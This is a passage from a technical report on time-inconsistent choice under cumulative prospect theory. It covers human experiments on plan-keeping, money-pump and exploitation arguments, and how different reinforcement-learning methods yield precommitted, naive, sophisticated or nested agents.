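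Regret also does not necessarily cause time inconsistency. An agent that foresees its regret and always measures it the same way can add the highest price so far to the state and use an ordinary Bellman recursion. An investor who holds a losing share may then be following the original plan. Researchers can distinguish this investor from a naive CPT agent only if they let people state plans that depend on past prices. A pair of fixed limits does not allow this.

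### Do people foresee their own choices?

The evidence that people depart from their plans is strong, because it comes from different tasks and from experiments that control the odds. It is harder to establish whether people expect to depart from them. In the coin-flip experiment, 95% of people played when their limits were binding and 82% when they had no limits. A naive agent would be equally willing to play either way, while a sophisticated agent might play only if it could bind itself. Heimer and colleagues therefore interpret the 13-point gap as evidence that some people are sophisticated.

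The researchers checked several other explanations for the willingness to play with limits. Telling people that no strategy could change the expected result made no difference, and neither did asking them to decide whether to play before they set their limits. People also found the version with limits at least as complex as the one without, so simplicity probably doesn't explain its appeal.

Another of their experiments, with 149 people, makes the interpretation less certain. Everyone set limits, learned whether these were binding, and then decided whether to play. People were about as willing to play with non-binding limits as with binding ones, yet 81% of those who reached a non-binding limit went on to take more risk. A fully sophisticated agent would have known the limit would not hold. The participants may have been aware of the temptation but too confident that a stated limit would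 help them resist it, which is one of the two forms of naivety Barberis describes. Alternatively, setting limits may have drawn their attention to an attractive plan they would not otherwise have considered.

#### Sorting people into types

In 2009, Lotito and John Hey tried to classify people using both their choices in decision trees and the amounts at which they valued those trees. They found that most people were naive or resolute and very few were sophisticated. In a 2011 experiment with a different task, Hey and Luca Panaccione classified most participants as resolute, a sizeable minority as sophisticated and few as naive.

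The two results differ on how common naivety is, and the two-flip problem shows why people are hard to classify. A player who enters and then flips again could be resolute or could have preferences that never conflict. A player who declines could be sophisticated or could dislike risk. For some sure prizes, such as $60, naive and sophisticated players also act alike. Researchers therefore have to estimate each person's preferences before inferring their type, and an error in the estimate can change the classification.

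#### Failing to predict an easy choice

People may mispredict their choices even when their preferences do not conflict. In a study now in the *Journal of the European Economic Association*, about 60% of participants reacted to a bad outcome that they would never accept, according to the University of Miami's *Why people struggle to predict their own future decisions* (2026). Chakraborty and Kendall give the details in an earlier version, *Noisy Foresight* (2022).

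Each participant had $1 and chose how much to withdraw immediately and how much to leave invested. In one version, each dollar withdrawn paid $1.50. Each dollar left invested was equally likely to receive an offer of $2.20 or a low offer of between nothing and $1. The participant could refuse either offer and take $1 per dollar instead. The size of the low offer should not have affected the first decision, since nobody would want to accept less than $1.

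Chakraborty and Kendall recruited 249 people for this task and excluded those who repeatedly accepted an inferior amount in the second step. Of the 214 who remained, about 60% invested less on average when the low offer was worse. They almost always refused that offer when it came, but twenty rounds did not noticeably change their first decisions. Inattention does not explain the result, because close to 90% of the 44% who passed a separate test, by fully investing in a lottery in which they could not lose, made the same mistake.

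This mistake does not fit the usual types, because naive and sophisticated agents would both expect to refuse the low offer and so would ignore its size. Chakraborty and Kendall found the best fit with a "noisy self" model, in which people expect to choose wrongly some of the time, especially when the options are close in value. Most participants also seemed to give later payoffs less weight, even though they received all the money at the same time.

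The study did not test CPT or involve a conflict between present and future preferences. But if people cannot predict that they will take $1 over nothing, it seems unlikely that many can work backwards through 26 coin flips and foresee how their attitude to risk will change. Full sophistication is therefore a demanding assumption, even for people who know they sometimes break their plans.

Uncertainty about one's own choices can also look like naivety. Suppose a player in the two-flip problem thinks they are equally likely to keep the $50 or flip again after heads. They value the game at 28.5, more than the sure $25, so they enter, and after heads they keep the $50. A naive player would do the same, but this player was not confident of carrying out any plan. Coutts and Toussaert (2025), in *Beliefs about Choice Reversals*, point out that studies of naivety typically ask people for a single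 prediction, which hides such doubts. Their own experiment examines how uncertain people are about their later choices, but those choices are about how much work to do, not how much risk to take.

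## Can a time-inconsistent agent be exploited?

A money pump is a series of trades that leaves an agent with something it had at the start but less money, even though the agent finds each trade acceptable when it is offered. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) also requires that the agent know in advance which offers are coming, because losing to someone with better information need not be irrational. A pump therefore produces a certain loss, whereas an agent that knowingly accepts an unfavorable bet may still win.

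### A pump for the two-flip player

Suppose a naive player holds a ticket that pays $50 if the first coin lands heads. A trader offers to swap it for a ticket that pays $100 if both coins land heads. Values are linear and d = 0.65. The player has some cash and counts all its money as gains, so a fee of $2 lowers every score by 2. The scores below leave out the cash.

| Moment | Refuse the swap | Accept the swap |
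|---|---|---|
| Before the first flip, fee $2 | $50 ticket: 21.9 | $100 ticket: 29.3 − 2 = 27.3 |
| After heads, fee $3 | $100 ticket: 43.9 | $50 ticket: 50 − 3 = 47 |

The player accepts both swaps. After heads, it has its original ticket back and is $5 poorer than if it had refused to trade. After tails, both tickets are worthless and it is $2 poorer. The trader takes no risk and could charge up to about $7.39 for the first swap and $6.12 for the second.

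The pump then stops because the player holds a sure $50. To continue, the trader needs another unresolved risk over which the player's preferences will reverse. A trader can exploit cyclic preferences repeatedly without a new risk. Gustafsson describes a professor who prefers contract A to B, B to C and C to A, and pays a dean $20 for each exchange. After three payments the professor has the original contract again, and the dean can start over. A CPT agent has no such cycle because at any one moment it ranks all gambles by a single score.

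Loss aversion changes the fees the trader can charge. If the reference point is the player's wealth before any fees, paying a fee and winning nothing is a loss. Raising λ from 1 to 2.25 cuts the highest acceptable first fee from $8.28 to $4.50, because the player will probably end with that loss. (These limits differ from the earlier ones because gains and losses now have separate weights.) But after a first fee of $2 and a win, the higher λ raises the highest acceptable second fee from $5.88 to $6.98, because swapping back removes the risk of ending with a loss. A player who instead feels each fee as a separate loss would pay at most $3.28 for the first fee and $2.72 for the second, so the trader would have to lower the second fee.

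### What the trader needs

A naive player accepts the first offer even if it knows about the second, because it plans to refuse the second. Gustafsson distinguishes this naive choice from myopic choice, in which an agent treats each offer as the last it will get, but the trader can money-pump either kind of agent.

The trader has to offer the swaps separately. If it proposed both together, the player would see that it would get its own ticket back and be $2 or $5 poorer. CPT never ranks a gamble above another that pays more in every outcome, so the player would refuse.

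The trader doesn't need to know the player's preferences, though knowing them helps in setting the fees. Suppose the trader makes both offers to everyone. An expected-utility maximizer may refuse the first swap, or may like risk enough to accept it and keep the $100 ticket. In the second case, the trader has $2 and is left with a bet that is fair on average.

Green (1987), in *"Making Book Against Oneself," the Independence Axiom, and Nonlinear Utility Theory*, proves a general result that includes the two-flip pump as a special case. He considers an outsider who knows an agent's preferences, can arrange for a risk to resolve in stages, and can offer a swap at each stage. The outsider can lead the agent from some risky starting position to one that never pays more and sometimes pays less if and only if the agent's preferences violate the independence axiom.

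To guarantee a profit, a trader must be able to observe the outcome of the agent's original gamble. In the two-flip pump, both tickets depend on the same first coin. If the trader had to use a different coin, it might owe the player $50 when the ticket it had taken in exchange was worthless. The player would still have worse prospects than before, but the trader would need many such players to be confident of a profit.

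#### Starting from sure money

Green's result for risky starting positions does not settle whether a trader can money-pump someone who has only cash. He proves that a trader can do so exactly when the person's preferences are not quasi-convex. CPT preferences are not quasi-convex, since they can rank a mixture of two gambles above both gambles.

The player described earlier values a coin toss between a sure $18 and a 10% chance of $100 at $18.38. Suppose it has $18.30 and pays a trader all of it for the result of the toss. If the coin selects the $18, the player has lost 30 cents. If the coin selects the 10% chance of $100, the player values that chance at $17.87, so it sells it back to the trader for $17.90. The player has then lost 40 cents, and the trader never has to pay the $100.

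This pump starts and ends with a sure amount of money, so the trader can repeat it. If the value function is linear, the trader can shrink all the amounts in proportion to what the player has left. After 100 rounds, the player would have about a seventh of its money. Each round still needs a new coin toss and a new reversal, but here the trader can supply the toss.

Green concludes that the threat of manipulation is a strong argument for quasi-convex preferences but only a qualified one for independence. An agent with quasi-convex preferences that violate independence is vulnerable only if it holds a suitable risk, so the argument for independence requires showing that such risks are common.

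### The price of commitment

A sophisticated player avoids the ticket pump by refusing the first swap, because it knows it would swap back after heads and the first fee would buy nothing. But it also gives up the plan worth 29.3. If it can take a sure $25 instead of playing, it takes the money, though it would pay up to $4.30 for a device that made it flip again after heads. If it holds the $50 ticket and has no $25 offer, it would pay up to about $7.39 for a $100 ticket that nobody could later swap or buy back.

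A trader can also create the need for commitment, as in Gustafsson's pump for violations of independence. In the two-flip problem, the player already owns the $100 ticket, and the trader announces that after heads it will offer $50 for the ticket. The sophisticated player knows it will accept, which lowers the ticket's value to 21.9. The trader then offers to withdraw the announcement for $5. Without the announced offer the ticket is worth 29.3, so paying leaves the player with 29.3 − 5 = 24.3, and it pays. It keeps the ticket it already had and is $5 poorer in every outcome than if it had refused both offers.

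Backward reasoning often depends on doubtful assumptions about what an agent would do after making a mistake. Gustafsson's pump avoids most of these assumptions because a player who pays at the start has no further choices.

One objection is that the player could not have kept the ticket for free, since it had no way to make its later self refuse the $50. Gustafsson replies that the argument is against the preferences that prevent the player from doing so, not against the choice to pay. This reply is convincing as a comparison with expected utility, under which the player would have no reason to pay. However, the player understands its situation and pays to restrict its own later choices, much as people may prefer to gamble with binding limits.

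#### Can resolve replace payment?

A resolute player needs no device. In the ticket pump, it pays $2 for the $100 ticket and keeps it. In Gustafsson's version, it refuses to pay the $5 and later refuses the $50. Gustafsson argues that no account of how it does this rescues its preferences:

- If it prefers the $50 after heads but refuses it, it acts against its own preference.
- If adopting the plan changes its preferences, it has avoided the pump by giving up the preferences that the argument criticizes.
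- If adopting the plan makes the $50 impossible to accept, the player has a commitment device that the original problem did not include, and using it could be costly.
- If it cares about keeping to the plan for its own sake, it gives weight to a past decision whose reasons no longer apply, as people do when they refuse to ignore sunk costs.

These objections concern whether resolve is rational. A player that keeps to its plan still loses nothing to the trader, whatever explains its resolve. Gustafsson's case also assumes that branches of the problem the agent can no longer reach are irrelevant to its choice, a premise that Machina rejects in the dispute over consequentialism.

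### Paying to learn everything at once

A nested player values the $50 ticket at 21.9 and the $100 ticket at 19.3 before the first flip, so it refuses to pay for the first swap. It still prefers the $50 ticket after heads. Because its preferences do not reverse, this money pump does not work on it.

But the nested player values the $100 ticket at 29.3 instead of 19.3 if it learns the result from a single announcement. It would therefore pay up to about $10 for someone to flip both coins out of sight and announce only whether it has won, although this changes neither its chance of winning nor the choices available to it.

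In *Preferences for One-Shot Resolution of Uncertainty and Allais-Type Behavior*, Dillenberger (2010) calls such a payment the gradual resolution premium. He proves that an agent with nested preferences always prefers to learn everything at once if and only if its preferences satisfy negative certainty independence. Under this condition, if a gamble is at least as good as a sure amount, mixing both with the same third gamble cannot make the sure amount the better choice. The condition allows the usual preference for certainty in the common-ratio effect but excludes the opposite pattern.

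The premium can be nearly the whole value of a gamble. Dillenberger shows this by splitting a single draw into many. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if most of a series of fair coin tosses land heads. With an odd number of tosses, the chance of winning is always 1/2, so the ticket is worth about $43.90 to a player who learns only the final result. A nested player who watches every toss underweights the chance of heads on each one, and values the ticket at about $11 for 101 tosses and half a cent for 1,001. With 1,001 tosses, someone who controlled the announcements could charge this player almost $44 to reveal only the final result.

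However, a nested CPT player does not always prefer a single announcement. Dillenberger proves that no rank-dependent preferences do, except expected utility. For example, suppose a coin flip decides whether the player gets a sure $50 or a 60.4% chance of $100. The player values both at about $50, so the gamble is worth about $50 if it learns the result of the flip first. If it learns only the final payment, the gamble is worth $48.40. The player would therefore pay up to $1.60 for the extra announcement.

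The player gets something it wants in return for these payments, so they are not money pumps in Gustafsson's sense. Their size is still a useful test of the model. People seem to dislike frequent news. Dillenberger cites an experiment in which everyone had to commit a fixed investment for three periods, and those who would hear the result of every draw invested less than those who would hear only the final one. It is much harder to believe that people would give up almost an entire ticket. A similar doubt arises in finance. *Time consistency and separation* (Kubler, Selden and Wei, 2026) mentions an earlier calculation that consumers in one widely used model would give up about 30% of their lifetime consumption to learn everything early, even though they could not use the information.

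### Large losses without a pump

An agent can lose heavily under CPT even without being time inconsistent. *Risk-neutral firms can extract unbounded profits from consumers with prospect theory preferences* (Azevedo and Gottlieb, 2012) shows that a firm that cares only about its average profit can make that average as large as it likes with a single gamble that a consumer will accept. The paper's conditions for this result hold for virtually all the functions that researchers use.

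For example, suppose a consumer with the 1992 value function and d = 0.65 is offered a $1,000 lottery ticket that gives a one-in-a-million chance of ending $70 million ahead. The decision weight of winning is about 0.000126, or 126 times the probability. The possible gain adds about 1,008 to the ticket's score and the likely loss subtracts 982, so the consumer buys. On average, the firm selling the ticket pays out $70 and keeps $930.

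Because the value function is a power function, multiplying the price and the prize by the same positive factor doesn't change the sign of the score. The consumer therefore also buys a ticket that costs $1 million and offers $70 billion, and the firm earns $930,000 on average. *Risk Robust Mechanism Design for a Prospect Theoretic Buyer* (Liu, Miller and Psomas) similarly finds that a seller of several items can use extreme lotteries to extract any amount of revenue from a CPT buyer.

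Foresight and commitment do not help, since the consumer makes only one decision and never regrets it before the draw. The loss is not certain, because the consumer might win. As in the ill-posed investment problems, the model leaves out limited wealth and the difficulty of paying such prizes, and the decision weight of a one-in-a-million chance is extrapolated.

A naive agent can lose everything even if no firm exploits it. Ebert and Strack stress that their gambler plays until bankruptcy without anyone manipulating him.

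### Does competition protect such agents?

The trader in the two-flip pump can charge fees because the player has nobody else to trade with. Both tickets pay $25 on average, so competing traders who care only about average profit would exchange them for free. The player would still swap twice after heads, but end up with its original ticket and all its money.

Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, prove that in a competitive equilibrium, no consumer who spreads consumption over time makes a series of trades that strictly reduces what they started with, even if they are wrong about their own future behaviour. Laibson (2018), in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, illustrates this with a naive consumer who gives each future day half the weight of today and believes that tomorrow they will weigh the remaining days equally.

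| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption at the start | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| After a monopolist's first offer | 2.91 | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| After a monopolist's second offer | 2.91 | 1.84 | 0.92 |
| After trading in a competitive market | 3 | 2 | 1 |

On day 1, the consumer gives up a little consumption to have it divided evenly between days 2 and 3. On day 2, they want to consume more that day, so they pay the monopolist to undo the division. They end up with less on every day than they started with. In the competitive market, they also trade twice, but at prices that return them to where they started.

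If competition prevents money pumps, their absence is little evidence of what people prefer. This weakens a common defence of standard preferences, which holds that money pumps would ruin people with any other preferences, or that the rarity of money pumps proves other preferences are rare.

The protection has limits because trading may be costly even when traders earn no profit, and a naive agent pays these costs each time it changes its mind. Yariv and Laibson (2004), an earlier version of *Safety in Markets*, finds that with transaction costs, money pumps are plausible only for agents who mispredict their own behaviour.

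Competition can also leave every self worse off without a money pump. In another of Laibson's examples, a sophisticated consumer starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 over three days and trades to 3, 2 and 1. The total is unchanged, but the consumer is worse off each day by that day's preferences. The day-1 self could avoid this by buying a commitment, as long as no third party would later help the consumer escape it. Likewise, the two-flip player's non-transferable ticket is useless as a commitment if someone will pay $50 after heads for a promise of the winnings.

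Laibson and Yariv's theorem does not cover CPT applied to a whole return. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* notes that the theorem requires preferences at each date to be time separable, meaning that the value of a consumption plan is the sum of separate values for consumption at different times. A CPT score of total winnings is not such a sum.

For the gambles that Azevedo and Gottlieb study, standard competitive models have no equilibrium, because a firm can always respond to a rival's lottery with one that the consumer prefers and that earns a higher average profit.

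## Which kind of agent reinforcement learning produces

So far, this report has treated an agent's type as an assumption about how it chooses. In reinforcement learning, the type depends on how designers train and run the agent. An algorithm can apply the CPT score to whole episodes, to single steps, or to whatever remains from the current state. Two algorithms that differ in this way can produce agents that act differently at the second coin, even if they use the same rewards and CPT functions.

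### Scoring whole episodes

The most direct method treats each episode, or complete run, as one draw from a gamble. The algorithm runs the current policy many times, computes the CPT score of the total returns, and changes the policy to raise that score. This training aims to produce a precommitted agent, since such an agent maximizes the same score and the finished policy acts without solving the problem again. The agent needs no commitment device because its parameters stay fixed while it acts.

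#### Ranking returns and perturbing the policy

Prashanth, Jie and colleagues (2015), in *Cumulative Prospect Theory Meets Reinforcement Learning*, developed the first method of this kind. They run a policy n times and rank the returns. In the formula that Jie, Prashanth and colleagues give in *Stochastic optimization in a cumulative prospect theory framework*, the journal version, the i-th lowest return has the weight

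w((n + 1 − i)/n) − w((n − i)/n)

if it is a gain, and losses count from the other end. Suppose that four runs of the plan to flip again in the two-flip problem return $0, $0, $0 and $100. With d = 0.65, the estimate is 100 · w(1/4) = 29.3, which is exactly right. But four runs often contain no win or several, and the errors do not cancel because w is curved. The average estimate from four runs is only 24.8.

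More runs reduce the error, but slowly if w is steep. When the slope of w is bounded, halving the guaranteed error takes four times as many runs. For Tversky and Kahneman's function with d = 0.65, it takes about 8.4 times as many. Jie and colleagues prove that no estimator has a better worst-case rate for weighting functions this steep.

To improve the policy, the algorithm randomly chooses a small increase or decrease for each parameter. It estimates the score with these changes and with the opposite changes, then moves the parameters in the direction that scored better. Each step needs only two score estimates, however many parameters there are. Each estimate needs more runs as training goes on, because the algorithm divides the difference between the two scores by an ever smaller change in the parameters, which magnifies any bias in the estimates.

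Jie and colleagues tested the method on traffic lights at a simulated junction with 12 routes. The reference point was the delay under lights with fixed timings, so a shorter delay counted as a gain. Lights trained to minimize the average delay had an average delay of 111.67 and a CPT value of 53.31, compared with 116.21 and 59.91 for lights trained on the CPT value. Drivers waited 4% longer on average under the CPT-trained lights but avoided the very long delays that the other policy sometimes caused.

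The experiment shows that the search can find policies with higher scores. It reveals little about changes of plan, because the scores are based on the separate delays of many drivers on each route, not on the total return of an episode.

#### The weight each return receives

Lepel and Barakat use more information from each episode. Their starting point is the policy gradient, a standard method that makes actions more likely in proportion to the return that followed them. They prove that the gradient of the CPT score J has the same form, with a transformed return φ(R) in place of the return R:

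∇J = E[ φ(R) · Σ_t ∇ log π(a_t | h_t) ]

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters, and a_t and h_t are the action and history at time t. For a gain x,

φ(x) = ∫ w₊′(P(v(R) > z)) dz, with z running from 0 to v(x)

and losses have a corresponding negative term. Each slice of value counts according to the slope of the weighting function at the probability of exceeding it. The algorithm estimates these probabilities from ranked returns.

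In the two-flip problem with prizes of $50 and $100, suppose the current policy flips again half the time after heads. The table shows the average φ(R) after each action.

| Action after heads | Ordinary training | CPT, episodes start before the first flip | CPT, episodes start after heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the $50 | 50 | 28.5 | 38.5 |
| Flip again | 50 | 36.1 | 35.3 |

The same training rule makes flipping again more likely when episodes start before the first flip, but makes keeping the $50 more likely when they start after heads. This is because φ depends on how returns rank among all episodes, which include those where the first coin landed tails only if episodes start before the first flip. The objective therefore depends on where episodes start.

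#### Local optima and steep weights

Lepel and Barakat prove that, under their conditions, the parameters converge to stationary points, where the gradient is zero but the policy may not be the best one. For example, an agent might choose once between a sure $43 and a coin flip for $100, which has a CPT value of 43.9. If its initial policy flips with a probability below about 24%, following the gradient leads it to keep the $43. This happens because a small chance of flipping adds a little decision weight to the $100 but takes more from the $43.

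Lepel and Barakat ran into this problem in a simulation of a car crossing a city. The best route for a risk-neutral driver was also a local optimum for a risk-averse one, and training sometimes got stuck there. They rewarded randomness early in training to encourage exploration, and on the larger grid they first trained the policy briefly without risk aversion.

The proof also requires the slope of w to change smoothly, which rules out Tversky and Kahneman's function because its slope is infinite at 0 and 1. Lepel and Barakat suggest cutting off a small part ε at each end and stretching the rest to run from 0 to 1. With ε = 0.01 and d = 0.65, this reduces the weight of a 1-in-1,000 chance from 0.011 to 0.003. The guarantee therefore applies to an agent that overweights long shots much less than one using the original function.

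#### What the experiments found

One experiment used the choice between a sure payoff of 1 and an even chance of 0 or 1.5, where the best policy gambles 20% of the time. Over 100 training runs for each batch size, the learned policies approached this optimum, with an error roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size. With small batches, they gambled too often.

In another experiment, a policy trained on CPT chose a sure gain of 2 over an even chance of 5 or nothing, but chose the gamble when the amounts were losses. Lepel and Barakat's value function with an exponent of 0.6 produces both choices without probability weighting, since 2^0.6 = 1.52 exceeds ½ · 5^0.6 = 1.31, although they say that expected utility cannot reproduce both. The experiment therefore shows the effect of a reference point and the value function's curvature, which do not cause time inconsistency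 while the reference point stays fixed.

They also compared their algorithm with the perturbation method on grids of 3 × 3, 5 × 5 and 9 × 9 squares. The perturbation method did worse as the grid grew, while theirs continued to perform well. This fits their theory, in which the number of episodes needed for an accurate gradient grows only with the logarithm of the number of parameters.

#### Policies without access to accumulated reward

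A policy that does not receive the accumulated reward as an input must act the same way after good and bad luck. Lepel and Barakat illustrate this limitation with an agent that first wins or loses 1 with equal probability, then chooses between a sure 1, an even chance of 0 or 3, and nothing. Suppose the agent values gains and losses linearly, but counts losses 2.25 times as much as gains, and does not apply probability weighting.

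After a win, the gamble scores higher (2.5 against 2), and after a loss, the sure 1 scores higher (0 against −0.125). An agent that knows what it has won can choose the better option in each case and score 1.25. Without this information, its best policy is to always gamble, which scores 1.19. Lepel and Barakat found the same kind of gap between trained policies for one utility function, but none for an exponential one.

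Most of the policy networks in the experiments received no explicit history, and some received a few past states. Such a network can learn only plans that its inputs allow, so it may behave differently from a fully precommitted agent even if training works perfectly.

#### Deep networks

In *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization*, Markowitz, Gardner and colleagues (2022) train deep neural networks on an objective inspired by CPT. The objective weights whole episodes by rank but does not treat gains and losses separately. In simulated robot tasks, they find that moderately pessimistic weights, which emphasize the worst episodes, can reduce costs while raising total reward.

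Markowitz and colleagues' update multiplies each episode's utility by the slope of the weighting function at its rank. This is not generally the gradient of their objective. If a policy is equally likely to take a sure $50 or a coin flip for $100, the update without a baseline favours the flip (58.7 against 30.6), although the sure $50 scores higher on the objective. Subtracting a baseline of $50 from every return makes the update favour the sure $50. The baseline therefore affects which choice the agent learns here, although they state that a baseline introduces no bias. The trained policy still carries out a fixed plan, but that plan may not have the best score.

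### Scoring each step

Algorithms that put the CPT score into a one-step update, such as the CPT version of SARSA by Ramasubramanian and colleagues, train nested agents. If the sure prize after heads is $40, such an agent takes the $25 at the start, while an agent trained on whole episodes enters and flips again. Researchers call both training methods reinforcement learning with CPT, so readers can't tell from the name which kind of agent a method produces.

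### Acting on a learned return distribution

Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the distribution of future returns for each state and action, not just the mean. The agent can then choose the action whose distribution has the highest score. Suppose the distributions describe the total return under the agent's own policy, including the reward already accumulated. If choosing actions this way leaves the policy unchanged, every choice is a best response to the agent's later choices, so the policy is an equilibrium and the agent is sophisticated.

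#### Evidence from CVaR

Research on this rule has focused on conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return in the worst fraction α of outcomes. CVaR is a special case of a CPT score, with a linear value function and zero weight on all better outcomes. Static CVaR takes this average once, over the whole return, while dynamic CVaR takes it at every step.

Lim and Malik prove by counterexample in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* that the greedy rule can miss both optima. In one example, with numbers that meet their conditions, an agent receives 1 with probability 1/2 and otherwise chooses between a sure 0.1 and a gamble that gives 1 with probability 1/2 and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.4, a plan to gamble scores 0.375 at the start and a plan to take the 0.1 scores 0.1. But if the agent reaches the choice, the gamble scores 0 because the worst 40% of its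 outcomes are all 0, so the greedy agent takes the 0.1.

In a second example, the agent must choose at the start between a sure 0.1 and two chances of winning 1, with no later decision. The greedy agent takes the gamble, which scores 0.375, while a nested agent values it at 0 and takes the 0.1. A sophisticated agent would make exactly these choices, although Lim and Malik present the results as failures of the algorithm. The examples have the same structure as the two-flip problem with sure prizes of $50 and $40.

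*Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the sophisticated choice leads to a poor result. In each of two rounds, an agent can lose 5 for certain or take a gamble that wins 100 with probability 0.9 and loses 10 otherwise. The agent maximizes CVaR with α = 0.1. Evaluated at the start, gambling twice scores 79 (the paper prints 7.9, apparently because it omits the division by α). But in the second round the gamble scores −10 and the sure loss −5, so the agent takes the sure loss. Knowing this, it also prefers the sure loss in the first round. It ends with −10, whereas gambling twice would yield 178 on average.

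Zhou and colleagues prove that the greedy update is not a contraction unless the objective is essentially the mean. The update still converges in this example, although they say it does not. Once the second round's values are correct, one more update gives the agent's final policy, and further updates do not change it. This policy is an equilibrium but not the best initial plan.

#### When the mapping holds

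Convergence is easiest to obtain when the horizon is finite and the algorithm updates the last step first. *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems* (2021) builds such a procedure for time-inconsistent objectives and reports that it converges to an equilibrium policy. Algorithms that update all states at once from noisy estimates are not generally guaranteed to converge to one.

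CPT also requires the stored distributions to include past rewards. For CVaR, money already won adds the same amount to every action's score, so the agent can ignore it. Under CPT, an agent that scores only future rewards measures them from zero at every state, so its reference point moves to its current wealth. After winning $50, it would see the second flip as an even chance of winning or losing $50, and would refuse it if it were at all loss averse.

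#### Turning the greedy agent into a precommitted one

Several algorithms use return distributions but aim for the best initial plan. Lim and Malik's agent starts with a target, subtracts each reward from it, and chooses the action with the smallest expected shortfall. In their first example, the target is 1, and if the first chance fails, the expected shortfall is 0.5 for the gamble and 0.9 for the sure 0.1, so the agent gambles as planned. They prove that this method works when the learned distributions are correct and the problem has a unique optimal policy that depends only on the state. It is still unknown whether their learning rule always finds those distributions.

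*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* proves the broader result that, for static CVaR, keeping a running total in the state and searching over its starting value gives a policy as close to the initial optimum as one wishes. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) proves that a Q-learning method with the same goal converges, and tests it on small problems that fit in a table. These methods rely on the special form of CVaR, which becomes an expected utility once the target is fixed.

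Zhou and colleagues instead estimate the return of the whole trajectory given the history. Their histories record states and actions but not rewards, so a past gamble still counts as uncertain after it has paid out. An agent that maximizes this score gambles in both rounds of their example, much as Machina's agent would. But in the two-flip problem, the agent reaches the second coin only if the first landed heads, so the history rules out tails and the agent would keep the $50.

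### Planning again while acting

A system is a naive agent if it searches for the plan with the highest CPT score from its current state, takes the first action, and then repeats the search. This is true whether the search uses an exact solver or more policy-gradient training.

Naive behaviour can also arise without any search. Markowitz and colleagues note that value-based methods apply the risk criterion at run time, to distributions the agent has already estimated. If those distributions come from a policy trained to maximize expected return, the agent wrongly predicts its later choices. Suppose the sure prize after heads is $49. The risk-neutral policy would flip again for an expected $50, so the distribution for entering contains a 1/4 chance of $100. The CPT agent values this at 29.3, so it refuses the $25 and enters. After heads, it values flipping again at 43.9, less than the sure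 49, and keeps the money.

The following table summarizes how well established each link between algorithm and type is.

| Method | Agent | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the score of whole episodes | Precommitted | Follows from the definition if training finds the best policy; general proofs reach only stationary points |
| Score each step | Nested | Follows from the definition; convergence proofs need further conditions |
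| Act greedily on the policy's own return distribution | Sophisticated | Follows from the definition if the policy stops changing; convergence results cover backward updates |
| Solve again at every step | Naive | Follows from the definition |

Experiments have not focused on whether agents keep to their initial plans as risks resolve. Jie and colleagues, Lepel and Barakat, and Markowitz and colleagues compare scores, returns and costs, which do not show whether an agent would abandon its plan. In *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026) train learners with prospect-theory preferences in repeated two-player games with two actions per player, and study how they fare against agents that maximize expected utility.

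### How predictable each agent is

| Agent | Does its initial plan forecast its behaviour? | Effect of adding a search for the best plan at each step | Would it pay for commitment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precommitted | Yes | Becomes naive | No |
| Naive | No | None | No |
| Sophisticated | Yes | Becomes naive | Yes |
| Nested | Yes | None, if the search uses nested values | No |

Ties are an exception, because consistent preferences guarantee a consistent policy only when the optimal policy is unique, as *Beyond CVaR* (2025) points out. A precommitted agent can also be hard to predict when two policies are nearly tied. In the two-flip problem, always flipping again scores 29.3 and flipping again only 70% of the time scores 29.1, so training only weakly pushes the agent to stop randomizing.

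#### Tests that start partway through

A fixed policy acts the same way in a test that starts at the second coin as it does at that coin in a full run, provided the tester reproduces all its inputs, including any accumulated reward. A naive agent does too if its search is reliable, because it solves the same problem in both cases. Tests that start partway through therefore predict a naive agent's behaviour better than its initial plan does.

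Such a test can mislead in two ways when the agent is precommitted. First, the agent's choice to flip again looks like a taste for risk, although it would keep the $50 if it had trained on that choice alone. Second, its behaviour is unreliable in states that its plan avoids. For example, if the sure payment at the start is $30 instead of $25, the best plan is to take it. Once the policy always takes the payment, its action at the second coin no longer affects the score, so training stops changing that action.

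#### Changing the steps

The length of a step matters most for nested agents. Suppose a designer replaces the second flip with two draws that each succeed with probability 0.707, and the agent must succeed on both to win $100. The chance of winning is still 1/2, but the nested value of the gamble falls from 43.9 to 32.2. A nested agent at the second coin would then keep a sure $40 that it would previously have given up. The other agents would not change their choice unless the designer also let them stop between the draws.

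Extra opportunities to stop give a naive agent more chances to abandon its plan, and they can make a sophisticated agent refuse to start, as with the investor who can trade every day. A precommitted agent can ignore an extra opportunity, so adding one never lowers the best score it can achieve.

#### Reasons to seek commitment

If an environment offers a device that forces the player to flip again after heads, a sophisticated agent should learn to pay up to $4.30 for it. A policy trained on whole episodes gains nothing from the device because it can already carry out the plan. A naive agent sees no need for the device because it wrongly believes it will carry out the plan, and a nested agent does not want to flip twice.

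This changes if designers add a component that replans after heads and include it in the training episodes. The part of the policy that acts before the first flip then learns what the replanner will do and becomes sophisticated. Training rewards that part for buying the device or otherwise preventing the replanner from acting. If designers add the replanner only after training, the first part has not learned this, and the system behaves naively.

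### Identifying a trained agent's type

An experimenter could use the two versions of the two-flip problem to identify a trained agent's type. They would train the same algorithm separately on each version, always with the option to take $25 instead of playing, and record what the agent does.

| Sure $50 after heads | Sure $40 after heads | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Enters, flips again | Enters, flips again | Precommitted |
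| Enters, keeps the $50 | Enters, flips again | Naive |
| Takes the $25 | Enters, flips again | Sophisticated |
| Takes the $25 | Takes the $25 | Nested |

Each type of agent produces a different pair of results, but agents without CPT preferences can produce some of the same pairs. A risk-averse expected-utility agent takes the $25 in both versions, like the nested agent, and a risk-loving one enters and flips again in both, like the precommitted agent. An agent that maximizes expected return is indifferent throughout the $50 version. In the $40 version, it prefers to flip again after heads but is indifferent between entering and taking the $25. Where it is indifferent, small training errors determine its choice.

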